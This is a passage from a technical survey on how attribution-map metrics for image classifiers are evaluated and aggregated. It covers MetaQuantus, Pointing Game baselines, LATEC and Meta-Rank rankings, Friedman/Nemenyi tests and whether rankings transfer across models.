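- S₁ = average p-value after minor disturbances
- S₂ = 1 − average p-value after disruptive disturbances
- R₁ = share of ranks that stay the same after minor disturbances
- R₂ = share of scores that get worse after disruptive disturbances

The p-values come from the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether the scores before and after a disturbance differ systematically. A high p-value means the test found little sign of a difference. For R₁, the software ranks the attribution methods separately on each image. The overall score, called meta-consistency, is the plain average:

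MC = (S₁ + S₂ + R₁ + R₂) / 4

Hedström and colleagues tested ten metrics on 206 ImageNet images with ResNet-18 and three attribution methods. The table below averages the results of the tests on images and on weights for six of these metrics. The last two rows are fake metrics the researchers built to check the framework. One always returns the same scores, and the other returns random numbers regardless of the map.

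| Metric | S₁ | S₂ | R₁ | R₂ | MC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel Flipping (a deletion test) | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Sparseness | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Max-Sensitivity | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.23 | 0.61 |
| Entropy (another complexity metric) | 0.20 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.56 |
| Pointing Game | 0.78 | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
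| Fake metric, constant | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Fake metric, random | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.31 |

The fake metrics show why both minor and disruptive disturbances are necessary. The constant fake gets perfect scores after minor disturbances and fails only after disruptive ones, while the random fake does well on S₂ but fails after minor disturbances. The fakes' averages also serve as baselines for the real metrics. Faithfulness correlation scores slightly below the constant fake, although the difference is well within its margin of error. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the Pointing Game scored 1, 0, 1 and 0 in one of the two tests, the same as the constant fake.

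The clearest result is faithfulness correlation's R₁ of 0.34. With three methods, a random ranking would keep each method in its place one third of the time, so even a barely visible disturbance changed the ranking about as much as reordering the methods at random would. Faithfulness correlation uses random sets of pixels, and a new draw can reorder the methods even if the map is unchanged. Its ranking on a single image is therefore nearly useless. An average over many images could still be stable, but R₁ doesn't measure that.

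The p-values make S₁ harder to interpret. When nothing has changed systematically, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so they average about 0.5. Most metrics that involve random sampling will therefore score about 0.5 on S₁, however reliable they are. A tiny but consistent change can push S₁ much lower. Entropy scored only 0.20, although it kept all three methods in the same order on every image.

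A deeper problem is that R₂ rates a metric higher if its scores get worse when the network is damaged. A good attribution method should be able to explain a damaged network faithfully, and if it does, a good faithfulness metric should still give it a high score. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption behind R₂ may not always hold and don't expect values close to 1.

Other results are more reassuring. The overall scores changed little when Hedström and colleagues used different sets of two to four attribution methods. Localization metrics also had similar profiles on a CNN and two transformers. Faithfulness correlation differed little across 12 combinations of three fill values and four subset sizes, though filling 102 pixels with the mean colour worked best.

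That last result seems to conflict with the findings of Tomsett and colleagues. So does Hedström and colleagues' finding that metrics for the same property resembled one another more than they resembled other metrics. But Hedström and colleagues correlated the four-number profiles above, not the metrics' scores for attribution methods. Two metrics can react to noise in the same way and still rank the methods in opposite orders, so both findings can be true.

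### Scores for meaningless maps

A metric's score is hard to interpret without knowing what a meaningless map would score. Nishankar and colleagues measured this for the Pointing Game, using the box around the object as the target. In their 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the box covers 59% of the image on average. A random point scored about 0.61, so a method that scores 0.64 is barely better than chance.

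The top of the scale has a similar problem. On ResNet-50, eight of the 11 methods scored at least 0.92. The boxes are large and usually central, so almost any compact map with its peak near the centre will score well. The centre of each photograph would therefore be a harder baseline to beat than a random point.

Nishankar and colleagues therefore also measured the share of each map's total attribution that fell inside the object's exact outline. A random map scores 0.18 on this version of the energy-based metric, because the average object covers 18% of the image.

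| Map | Pointing Game (chance 0.61) | Share inside the outline (chance 0.18) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM on MaxViT-S | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Grad-CAM on MobileViT-v2 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Grad-CAM on Swin-B | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Grad-CAM++ on MobileViT-v2 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Grad-CAM++ on Swin-B | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| VarGrad on EfficientViT-B2 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| Grad-CAM on EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.27 |

Grad-CAM's three perfect Pointing Game scores fall to between 0.51 and 0.60 on the other metric, and Grad-CAM++'s two fall to about 0.5. No map in the comparison scores above 0.60 on that metric. VarGrad matches or beats Grad-CAM on five of the eight backbones, although Grad-CAM usually scores higher on the Pointing Game. Grad-CAM's failure on EfficientViT-B2 shows up on both metrics, so the Pointing Game is better for detecting bad maps than for distinguishing between good ones.

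The Pointing Game, however, uses a box and only the heatmap's peak, while the second metric uses the object's exact outline and the whole heatmap. Checking whether the peak falls inside the exact outline would show how much of the drop comes from using the outline instead of the box. Most CAM maps also can't reach 1.00 on the second metric, because a coarse heatmap can't follow an outline closely. Nishankar and colleagues computed the second metric only for gradient and CAM methods, so it can't yet replace the Pointing Game for comparing all four of their method families.

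Hedström and colleagues suggest that localization metrics hardly react to disruption in the MetaQuantus results because even a scattered map often hits a large box. On digits pasted onto photographs, where the box covers only 25% of the image, the Pointing Game reacted much more strongly to one of the two kinds of disruption.

Robustness metrics also need a meaningless map for comparison, since a map that never changes gets a perfect Max-Sensitivity score. Attention rollout had the best score of all the methods on ViT-B/16, 0.09, but this is little evidence of its quality because its maps were nearly flat and its Pointing Game score was 0.64.

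### Metrics that can't separate the methods

Nishankar and colleagues also tested whether each metric ranks methods consistently enough across the eight backbones to tell the methods apart. They used the Friedman test, which compares average ranks, and corrected for testing five metrics.

| Metric | p-value | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Sparseness | 0.0000000018 | 0.0000000091 |
| Max-Sensitivity | 0.000063 | 0.00031 |
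| Pointing Game | 0.00015 | 0.00074 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 0.011 | 0.055 |
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.57 | 1.0 |

Faithfulness correlation could not distinguish between the methods. Its averages all lay between −0.072 and 0.085, where a perfect score is 1. The faithfulness estimate compares the scores of groups of pixels with the drop in the output when each group is removed. Its result just missed statistical significance after correction. Nishankar and colleagues consider that result inconclusive because a test on eight backbones has little statistical power.

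The settings explain much of the failure of faithfulness correlation. Each run replaced 224 random pixels, or 0.4% of the image. Such a small, scattered change rarely affects the output much, and different random sets of pixels will often have similar attribution totals. Each image also had only 20 runs, while the software's default is 100. Even if a map were unrelated to the output, a correlation over 20 runs would vary from image to image with a standard deviation of about 1/√19 = 0.23. The observed standard deviations were between 0.22 and 0.25.

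Nishankar and colleagues limit their conclusion to a configuration of 224 pixels, 20 runs and a single random seed. They reduced the number of runs to keep the experiment manageable, and say that other settings could change the size of the scores. They also say the result doesn't show that faithfulness is impossible to measure.

They call it a genuine null result, which goes too far. A high p-value means the test didn't find a consistent order across backbones, and a noisy metric would produce this even if the methods differed greatly in faithfulness. It also doesn't mean the methods are tied on each backbone. With 1,000 independent images and a standard deviation of 0.23, an average should be accurate to about 0.007, yet Grad-CAM++ scored 0.085 on EfficientViT-B1 and −0.036 on MobileViT-v2. These could be real differences that change direction between backbones, or effects of the single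 seed. Repeating the test with several seeds would help show which.

A metric that separates methods well isn't necessarily valid. Sparseness separated them best by far, but Nishankar and colleagues do not treat its ranking as a measure of quality.

### When a metric resembles a method

An attribution method has an advantage when the metric repeats the method's computation, as in the worked infidelity example with Occlusion. Klein and colleagues found a milder case on real images with Region Perturbation, a deletion test that replaces whole patches. The two would perform the same operation if the patches matched Occlusion's window and didn't overlap. In the benchmark, Occlusion used a window of 50 × 50 pixels and Region Perturbation used patches of 14 or 18 pixels a side, but Occlusion still ranked third of 17 under this metric.

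The table compares Region Perturbation with four other metrics. Pixel Flipping and Deletion remove a few pixels at a time, IROF removes superpixels, and ROAD fills in removed pixels from their surroundings. The numbers are ranks out of 17 on images.

| Method | Pixel Flipping | Deletion | Region Perturbation | IROF | ROAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 16 | 15 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Score-CAM | 12 | 13 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
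| Grad-CAM | 11 | 12 | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 13 | 14 | 12 | 2 | 5 |
| Attention rollout | 3 | 7 | 5 | 15 | 2 |
| Expected Gradients | 4 | 4 | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 10 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 12 |

Occlusion falls from 3rd to 16th when the metric removes a few pixels at a time instead of a patch. Klein and colleagues attribute this to Occlusion scoring whole regions, which leaves it unable to rank the pixels within them. However, a method that hides patches as the metric does can still rank low if its maps are poor. LIME and Kernel SHAP also hide square blocks, but they take the last two places under Region Perturbation.

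The rankings of the CAM methods depend just as strongly on the removed unit. All three rank in the bottom half under Deletion but take the top three places under IROF. Measuring faithfulness with only one of these metrics would therefore make CAM look like either the best family or one of the worst, depending on the metric.

ROAD ranks the three CAM methods and the three attention methods as the top six. These methods all produce smooth, coarse maps, and ROAD removes more information under a solid blob than under scattered dots, so the ranking may mean that ROAD is biased towards blobs. It may also mean that CAM and attention maps are more faithful, and that pixel-by-pixel deletion fails to show this because it produces unnatural images.

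Complexity metrics have the opposite bias. Klein and colleagues point out that all three of their complexity metrics treat each pixel separately and ignore its position. In a 16-pixel image where four pixels have equal scores and the rest have zero, sparseness is 0.75 whether the four form a square or are scattered, although most people would find the square simpler. The three metrics rank LRP first, DeepLIFT second and Integrated Gradients third, and put Grad-CAM between 11th and 13th. To Klein and colleagues, the CAM and attention maps look more localized and less noisy than those rankings imply. The complexity metrics are also the ones that always agreed in Levene's test, so metrics can agree strongly because they share a flaw.

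Nishankar and colleagues likewise warn that sparseness is confounded with map resolution, but they expect the opposite bias, suggesting that methods such as LIME and Grad-CAM may look sparser because their units are coarse. This can't be a general rule, because averaging the pixels in each cell removes the differences within it and so can never raise the Gini index. RISE, whose maps are also smooth, had the lowest sparseness in their benchmark, at most 0.04, while LIME had the highest. LIME's high scores more likely reflect how it divides the total attribution among segments. Resolution does affect sparseness, but assuming that coarse maps always score higher won't correct for it.

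Relative stability may have a similar bias. As usually defined, it divides the change in each pixel's score by the original score, so pixels with scores near zero, which are common in concentrated maps, can dominate the result. In the image results of Klein and colleagues, the ranks for relative input stability and sparseness correlate at −0.52 across the 17 methods. Expected Gradients ranks first for stability and last for sparseness, while LRP ranks 15th for stability and first for sparseness. This robustness metric may therefore partly measure how spread out a map is.

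### Wrong metrics or different properties?

When two metrics disagree, one of them may be wrong, or they may correctly measure different properties. Before choosing between these explanations, researchers should rule out noise. Even if two metrics measure exactly the same property, random error limits how well they can correlate:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

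Reliability here means the correlation between a metric's scores on two runs. Two metrics that measure the same property would correlate at only 0.39 if their reliabilities were 0.3 and 0.5. Low correlations between faithfulness metrics are therefore weak evidence that the metrics measure different properties, unless the study also reports how repeatable each metric is. More runs per image would reduce disagreement caused by low reliability.

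The remaining disagreements probably have different causes:

- Deletion tests that start from opposite ends of a map measure different properties, and there is no reason to expect the same ranking.
- Complexity metrics that ignore the position of pixels are wrong if the aim is to measure how easily people can understand a map. They are fine as measures of how unevenly the scores are distributed.
- The Pointing Game with large boxes measures localization too crudely to separate good maps.
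- The conflict between ROAD and Deletion remains open, and it matters most for comparing families, because it decides whether CAM methods look faithful.

Researchers could use dummy maps to help settle that last conflict. They could assign each Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients map to a different photograph, which keeps the map's shape but breaks its connection with the prediction. If ROAD gives the misplaced Grad-CAM maps better scores than the misplaced Integrated Gradients maps, the shape of Grad-CAM maps is raising their scores. It would then be fairer to compare the methods by the difference between their real scores and the scores of their misplaced maps. Since many photographs have a central object, each misplaced map should come from a photograph whose object is away from the center.

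Another way to test a metric is to deliberately make a map worse in a case where part of the correct attribution is known for certain. In Rao and colleagues' test with disconnected photographs, for example, any attribution to an unconnected photograph is an error, so moving some of a map's attribution to that photograph should lower its faithfulness score. A metric that gives the damaged map a higher score is wrong, whatever property it was designed to measure. Such cases are rare, and passing the test doesn't show that a metric works on ordinary networks.

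Evidence is also stronger when it comes from a test that works differently from both the method and the original metric. FunnyBirds was such a test for Kernel SHAP in You's comparison. But FunnyBirds and the single deletion score also use different images and networks, so the deletions that Kernel SHAP shares with that score may not be the only reason it lost its lead.

AXE, which Rawal, Fu, Delaney and Russell proposed in 2025 in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, goes further by leaving the inputs unaltered. It keeps only the features that an explanation ranks highest, finds other examples in the dataset with similar values for those features, and uses the model's outputs on these examples to predict its output on the original one. The more often the prediction is right, the better the explanation scores. AXE needs no answer key, and it avoids the dispute about fill values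 because it doesn't mask inputs.

Agreement between AXE and a deletion test is more convincing than agreement between two deletion tests. However, AXE may reward an explanation for choosing a feature that the model ignores if that feature is closely correlated with one the model uses. AXE is also better suited to tables than to photographs, because a column such as income means the same thing in every row, while the pixel at a given position may show a beak in one photograph and sky in the next. Applying AXE to images would require features that can be matched between photographs, such as the labelled parts in FunnyBirds.

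## Turning scores into a ranking

Researchers who evaluate attribution methods end up with thousands of scores and usually want to combine them into one ranking. Klein and colleagues used 378,000 scores to rank 17 methods for images and volumes and 14 for point clouds. How researchers combine the scores can determine which method ranks first, even if every score is sound.

### Why a plain average fails

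Metrics use different scales. Faithfulness correlation lies between −1 and 1, while Max-Sensitivity has no upper limit and lower values are better. For VarGrad on ViT-B/16, Nishankar and colleagues report a Max-Sensitivity of 16.4 and a Pointing Game score of 0.76. An average of the two would measure almost nothing but robustness, even if the sign of Max-Sensitivity were reversed so that higher is better.

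Averaging within one metric is also risky, because a few extreme values can decide the result. When Nishankar and colleagues measured the Max-Sensitivity of Grad-CAM++ on 100 images with EfficientViT-B1, the median was 0.71 and the mean was 276, mostly because one image scored about 23,000. Averaging across models has the same problem. VarGrad is more stable than LIME on six of the eight backbones, but its average Max-Sensitivity is much worse (12.1 versus 1.8), almost entirely because of Swin-B (73.5) and ViT-B/16.

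*Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) makes the same two objections to averaging classifiers' accuracy over datasets: the numbers may not be comparable, and one total failure can outweigh fair results elsewhere. Demšar allows that people sometimes want a failure to count that much. For example, someone who plans to use VarGrad on Swin-B should care about the 73.5. For a general comparison, though, most researchers replace the scores with ranks, which have no units and limit the effect of any one failure. However, ranks discard the size of a difference, so a lead of 0.001 counts as much as a lead of 10.

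An invented example shows how the choice of procedure matters. Methods A, B and C explain four models, and two metrics score the maps. Higher is better on both, but Metric 1 runs from 0 to 1 and Metric 2 from 0 to 100. Each entry is a median over images.

| Setting | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric 1, model 1 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.30 | A, B, C |
| Metric 1, model 2 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.35 | B, A, C |
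| Metric 1, model 3 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.40 | B, C, A |
| Metric 1, model 4 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.31 | B, A, C |
| Metric 2, model 1 | 20 | 40 | 60 | C, B, A |
| Metric 2, model 2 | 30 | 50 | 45 | B, C, A |
| Metric 2, model 3 | 35 | 45 | 55 | C, B, A |
| Metric 2, model 4 | 25 | 35 | 50 | C, B, A |

The average of all eight raw numbers is 14.0 for A, 21.5 for B and 26.4 for C. These averages put A, B and C in the same order as Metric 2 alone, because its numbers are about a hundred times larger than the others.

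### LATEC: average first, then rank

Klein and colleagues call their procedure "aggregate-then-rank". For each type of input, they

1. normalise the scores and take the median over the 50 images for each combination of method, dataset, model and metric
2. average these medians over all datasets and models
3. rank the methods separately under each metric
4. report each method's mean rank across the metrics for one property, with the standard deviation of those ranks.

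In the example, the averages under Metric 1 are 0.54 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.34 for C, so the order is A, B, C. Under Metric 2 they are 27.5, 42.5 and 52.5, so the order is C, B, A. All three methods have a mean rank of 2, but the standard deviation of the ranks is 0 for B, which came second both times, and 1 for A and C, which each came first once and last once.

The median limits the effect of unusual images, but unusual models can still distort the result in step 2. A leads under Metric 1 only because it scores 0.90 on model 1, while B scores higher on the other three models.

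The normalisation in step 1 can also change the ranking. In one appendix, Klein and colleagues normalise all the scores for a metric and dataset together. Their flow chart instead shows the 50 scores for each combination being rescaled separately to between 0 and 1, which would mean rescaling each method on its own. Suppose one method scores 0.80, 0.82 and 0.90 on three images and another scores 0.10, 0.18 and 0.20. Separate rescaling turns their medians into 0.2 and 0.8, so the method that did worse on every image ranks higher. Rescaling all the methods together avoids this reversal.

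Missing cells can also distort a ranking. LATEC's three attention methods run only on transformers, so their averages cover three dataset–model pairs per metric, while the other methods' averages cover nine. If a metric gives every method higher scores on transformers, the attention methods gain places for that reason alone. In Klein and colleagues' separate ranking for transformers, LRP Attention, which is LRP adapted to transformers, comes second of 17 for faithfulness on images. It shares fourth place in the combined ranking.

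The attention methods also best illustrate why a mean rank needs a measure of spread. The table covers the 11 faithfulness metrics on images.

| Method | Mean rank | Median rank | Standard deviation | Times in top 3 | Times in bottom 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP Attention | 7.5 | 6 | 6.0 | 3 | 3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 7.5 | 6 | 3.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 8.0 | 9 | 3.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Attention rollout | 8.8 | 8 | 5.2 | 3 | 3 |
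| Raw attention (last layer only) | 9.4 | 8 | 4.7 | 1 | 2 |

LRP Attention and Integrated Gradients have the same mean and median rank. Grad-CAM's ranks all fall between 3 and 12. Almost none of LRP Attention's ranks are near the middle. It comes first under Pixel Flipping, Region Perturbation and ROAD, and 16th or 17th under faithfulness correlation, IROF and Sufficiency. Random ranks would have a standard deviation of about 4.6, and LRP Attention's ranks vary more than that across metrics.

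When a method's ranks vary widely, readers should check the individual metrics. LRP Attention ranks last on Sufficiency, which measures whether images with similar maps receive the same label. Klein and colleagues warn that this metric hardly works on ImageNet, because a sample of 50 images from 1,000 classes will almost never include enough images with the same label. Without Sufficiency, the mean ranks would be 6.6 for LRP Attention and 7.0 for Integrated Gradients.

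### Meta-Rank: counting wins

Duan and colleagues use only the order of the methods in each setting. Their procedure, Meta-Rank, starts from the share of settings in which method p beats method q:

P(p, q) = settings in which p ranks above q / all settings

It then converts the share into log-odds:

L(p, q) = ln[P(p, q) / (1 − P(p, q))]

With 26 settings, winning 13 gives 0, winning 20 gives ln(20/6) = 1.20, and winning 25 gives ln(25/1) = 3.22. An extra win changes the value more near the ends of the scale. Going from 13 wins to 14 adds 0.15, while going from 24 to 25 adds 0.73.

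Finally, each method receives a score κ such that the difference between two scores matches their log-odds:

κₚ − κ_q = L(p, q) for every pair

In the example, B beats A in seven of eight settings, B beats C in five, and C beats A in five. This gives three equations:

κ_B − κ_A = ln(7/1) = 1.95

κ_B − κ_C = ln(5/3) = 0.51

κ_C − κ_A = ln(5/3) = 0.51

No set of scores satisfies all three, since the last two imply that κ_B − κ_A is 1.02. Duan and colleagues' eight methods produce 28 equations with eight unknowns, which will generally conflict in the same way. The standard remedy is least squares, which makes the total squared error as small as possible. Because only differences matter, one can also require the scores to sum to zero. The solution is then each method's total log-odds divided by the number of methods, m:

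κₚ = (1/m) × Σ_q L(p, q)

For the example, this gives 0.82 for B, 0 for C and −0.82 for A. LATEC's procedure left the three methods tied, but Meta-Rank puts B clearly first because it counts each of B's narrow wins over A as much as A's one large win.

Duan and colleagues rank the methods in each setting by the area under the accuracy curve. Each setting combines one of four image datasets, one of six CNNs and one of two deletion orders, MoRF or LeRF, though they do not test every combination.

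| Place | Method | Meta-Rank score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Input × Gradient | 2.32 |
| 2 | Integrated Gradients | 2.07 |
| 3 | DeepLIFT | 1.08 |
| 4 | Plain gradient | −0.05 |
| 5 | LRP | −0.22 |
| 6 | Guided Backpropagation | −0.26 |
| 7 | Guided Grad-CAM | −0.97 |
| 8 | Deconvolution | −3.97 |

Deconvolution is an early method that runs the network's layers in reverse. A negative score means only that a method did worse than the average of these eight methods, so the scores would change if the comparison included different methods.

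The difference between two methods' scores gives the expected share of settings in which one beats the other. The top two methods differ by 0.25, which implies odds of e^0.25 = 1.28 to 1, so the first would win in about 56% of settings, close to an even split. The gap between Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT implies that the higher-scoring method would win in about 73%.

If one method beats another in all 26 settings, its log-odds are ln(26/0), which is infinite, and the equations have no finite solution. Neither the paper nor Duan and colleagues' supplement gives a rule for this case, but the leaderboard suggests that it arose. The published scores sum to zero apart from rounding, as least-squares scores would. If every method had won at least one setting against every other, no log-odds could be below −3.22, and the lowest possible score would be −3.22 × 7/8 = −2.82. Deconvolution's score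 is −3.97, so it probably lost all 26 settings to at least one method, and the software must have replaced infinity with a finite number.

That number can affect the top of the table as well as the bottom. Suppose one leading method beat Deconvolution in all 26 settings and another beat it in 25. If the software caps the winning share at 0.999, the methods' log-odds are 6.91 and 3.22, which puts their scores 0.46 apart. If it instead adds half a win to each side, a common correction, the log-odds are 3.97 and 2.83, and the scores are 0.14 apart. The actual gap between the top two is 0.25, so first place could depend on a single setting against the weakest method and on an undocumented correction in the code. Anyone who uses Meta-Rank should state the correction and check whether the order survives a different one.

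### The Friedman test and the critical difference

Neither procedure shows whether the final order could be due to chance. Nishankar and colleagues therefore follow Demšar and use the Friedman test. They rank the methods on each backbone and average each method's ranks over the backbones. With k methods, N backbones and mean ranks Rⱼ, the test statistic is

χ² = [12N / (k(k + 1))] × [Σⱼ Rⱼ² − k(k + 1)²/4]

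It is zero when all the mean ranks are equal, and grows as they move apart.

For Metric 1 in the invented example, the mean ranks are 2.00 for A, 1.25 for B and 2.75 for C, so χ² = 4 × (13.125 − 12) = 4.5. If the methods were equivalent, a value at least this large would occur by chance one time in eight. B ranked first on three of the four models, but with so few models, that could be luck.

If the Friedman test finds a difference, the Nemenyi test looks for the pairs responsible. It declares two methods different if their mean ranks differ by more than a critical difference, which we can derive from the behaviour of random ranks. If a backbone orders k methods at random, the difference between the ranks of any two has a variance of k(k + 1)/6. Averaging over N independent backbones divides the variance by N. The critical difference is the square root of the result, multiplied by a factor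 q:

CD = q × √(k(k + 1) / (6N))

For a single pair chosen in advance, q would be 1.96. Eleven methods form 55 pairs, and some of those will differ widely by luck, so q rises to 3.219. This value comes from the studentized range, the distribution of the gap between the highest and lowest of several averages. Nishankar and colleagues have 11 methods with results on all eight backbones:

CD = 3.219 × √(11 × 12 / (6 × 8)) = 3.219 × 1.658 = 5.34

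The largest possible gap is 10, between a method that always comes first and one that always comes last. Only gaps of more than half that size can be statistically significant. The two attention methods were left out because the Friedman test needs a rank for every method on every backbone.

| Metric | Best method (mean rank) | Methods more than 5.34 ranks behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing Game | SmoothGrad (2.94) | Plain gradient, Input × Gradient |
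| Max-Sensitivity | RISE (2.50) | GradientSHAP, LIME |
| Sparseness | LIME (1.12) | Plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Occlusion, RISE |

Grad-CAM has no certified lead in the table, though Nishankar and colleagues recommend it as a low-compute default for localization on most transformers. They say they base their practical advice on large gaps in scores instead.

The published results include only comparisons with the best method, although the Nemenyi test covers every pair. Ranking the methods by their published Max-Sensitivity scores gives mean ranks of 2.63 for SmoothGrad, 4.38 for Grad-CAM, 8.25 for GradientSHAP and 9.88 for LIME. SmoothGrad is therefore also significantly more stable than GradientSHAP and LIME, and Grad-CAM is significantly more stable than LIME. In total, five of the 55 pairs differ significantly. RISE and SmoothGrad have almost the same mean rank.

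Their near miss on the faithfulness estimate may owe something to the choice of formula. Demšar describes the χ² version of the test as too conservative and gives a better one:

F = (N − 1)χ² / [N(k − 1) − χ²]

χ² was 22.9 for the faithfulness estimate, so F = 7 × 22.9 / (80 − 22.9) = 2.81. This lowers the p-value from 0.011 to about 0.006, or about 0.03 after correction for five metrics, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05. The published scores would then be enough to conclude that the plain gradient and RISE do better than LIME on this metric. But switching formulas after seeing the result is poor practice, so this is only a reason to use the F version from the start next time. The change makes no difference for faithfulness correlation, since F is only 0.84.

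Adding backbones would help slowly, because the critical difference shrinks only with the square root of their number. With 11 methods, it would take 26 backbones for a gap of three ranks to be statistically significant, and 228 for a gap of one rank. Researchers can also gain some power by choosing one method in advance and comparing the other ten only with that one, which allows a simpler correction and lowers the critical difference on eight backbones from 5.34 to 4.66. *An Extension on “Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets”* covers more powerful procedures for comparing every pair.

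### What counts as an independent observation

Nishankar and colleagues scored 1,000 images on each of eight backbones, but N in their formula is 8, not 8,000. Demšar likewise uses the number of datasets as the sample size, however many examples each one contains. With N = 8,000, the critical difference would be 0.17 and almost every gap would look significant, but the result would describe only those eight networks and give little idea of what to expect from a ninth.

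The reason is that the average difference between two methods varies for two reasons. Let σ_model be how much the true difference varies between models, and σ_image how much it varies between images for a given model. With K models and n separate images for each, the variance of the average is

σ_model² / K + σ_image² / (K × n)

Adding images shrinks only the second term. Suppose σ_model is 0.10 and σ_image is 0.25. Eight models with 50 images each give a standard error of 0.037, and raising the number of images to 1,000 per model lowers it only to 0.035. Sixteen models with 50 images each give 0.027, using 800 images in total instead of 8,000.

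Even the eight backbones are not fully independent, since all of them classify ImageNet categories and two are different sizes of the same design, EfficientViT. The Max-Sensitivity rankings of the 11 methods on those two have a rank correlation of 0.80, compared with an average of 0.38 over all pairs of backbones. Without EfficientViT-B1, the critical difference rises to 5.71 and the gap between RISE and GradientSHAP falls to 5.57, so the gap is no longer significant.

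The problem is larger for Meta-Rank. The 26 settings come from 13 trained networks, because Duan and colleagues count each network twice, once for each deletion order. Both orders use the same maps. The orders do not always agree, so the second adds some information, but less than a new network would. Suppose one method beats another under both orders on ten networks and loses under both on three. A sign test calculates how often a fair coin would give a result at least this lopsided. It gives p = 0.009 if all 26 settings are treated as independent (20 wins out of 26), but p = 0.09 if each network is counted once (ten wins out of 13).

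The 13 networks also share datasets and architectures. Five classify satellite images, so the satellite dataset supplies ten of the 26 settings, while the scene-recognition dataset Places-365 supplies four. ResNet-18 appears on all four datasets. Meta-Rank therefore gives an unintended advantage to methods that suit satellite images or ResNet-18 over methods that suit scenes.

Klein and colleagues compare two methods by applying the Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney test to the methods' lists of ranks, which treats each metric as a separate observation. But all the metrics are applied to maps from the same networks, and some of them, such as the versions of relative stability, are near-duplicates. The test can suggest whether two methods would keep their order under other metrics of the same kinds, but it can't show whether they would keep it on another model.

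Researchers can reduce these problems by first combining results that share a network, for example by averaging a method's ranks under the two deletion orders. They can also weight each dataset equally and estimate uncertainty by resampling whole networks instead of images or settings. These steps don't increase the number of datasets. If Duan and colleagues wanted to generalise to other datasets, N would be 4, and the critical difference for eight methods would be 5.25 ranks, when the largest possible difference is 7.

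## Testing whether a ranking holds on other datasets and models

Researchers can use the Friedman and Nemenyi tests to check whether one method beats another on average over several models. But someone with a new model wants to know whether the published ranking predicts how the methods will rank on that model. To measure how well a ranking transfers, researchers rank the same methods in two settings and correlate the rankings.

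### One correlation by hand

Suppose eight methods have these ranks in two settings.

| Method | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Setting 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 8 | 5 | 7 |
| Squared difference | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences d² add up to 20. With n methods and no ties, Spearman's correlation is

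ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / [n(n² − 1)] = 1 − 6 × 20 / (8 × 63) = 0.76

A correlation of 0.76 looks like good transfer, but it comes from only eight methods. Randomly shuffling one of the rankings would give correlations that average zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√7 = 0.38. About one shuffle in twenty would give a correlation of at least 0.74 in size, positive or negative, so 0.76 is only just beyond what chance would explain. If we treat the eight methods as a sample of all those researchers might have compared, an approximate 95% interval for the correlation runs from 0.10 to 0.96. Small changes in rank also matter. Swapping F and H, the last two methods in setting 2, would raise ρ to 0.81.

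Shuffled rankings show what correlation to expect if nothing transfers. It would be just as useful to estimate the highest correlation to expect, for example by ranking the methods twice on one model with different images. A correlation of 0.6 between two models is good if those two rankings correlate at 0.65, but poor if they correlate at 0.95.

### Three benchmarks with different answers

| | Klein and colleagues | Duan and colleagues | Nishankar and colleagues |
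|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2024 | 2024 | 2026 |
| Methods | 17 | 8 | 11 |
| Models | Two CNNs and a transformer per input type | Six CNNs | One CNN and seven transformers or hybrids |
| Datasets | Three per input type | Four | One |
| Basis of the ranking | Average rank over many metrics | Deletion test | Pointing Game |
| Conclusion | Mostly transfers within an input type | Rarely transfers | Transfers weakly |

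Duan and colleagues tested three CNNs on three datasets with both deletion orders, and called a correlation strong if it was above 0.8. When they changed only the model, 2 of 18 correlations were strong. When they changed only the dataset, 5 of 18 were. Both strong correlations between models came from ResNet-18 and Inception-v4 trained on food photographs, one for each deletion order. Some methods changed rank a lot. LRP came last on ImageNet with Inception-v4 but did much better with ResNet-18 and VGG-19. Guided Backpropagation did very well with VGG-19 on ImageNet but came third from last with VGG-19 on food.

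A cutoff of 0.8 is strict when only eight methods are ranked. Even if every true correlation were exactly 0.8, random error would push about half of the measured ones below it. Only two of the 18 measured correlations met the cutoff, well short of half, so the typical correlation is probably lower than 0.8, but we can't tell from this count whether it is 0.7 or 0.1.

Rankings were much more stable across training checkpoints. Duan and colleagues saved a ResNet-18 at several points while it learned to classify satellite images, and ranked the methods on each version. For both deletion orders, the ranking after 200 epochs differed in only one respect from those after 100 and 150. This comes closest to an estimate of the most agreement the test could show, and it suggests that the disagreement between models isn't just instability in the test. The estimate is generous, though, because later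 checkpoints are small modifications of earlier ones. Retraining the network from a new random start would be a harder test.

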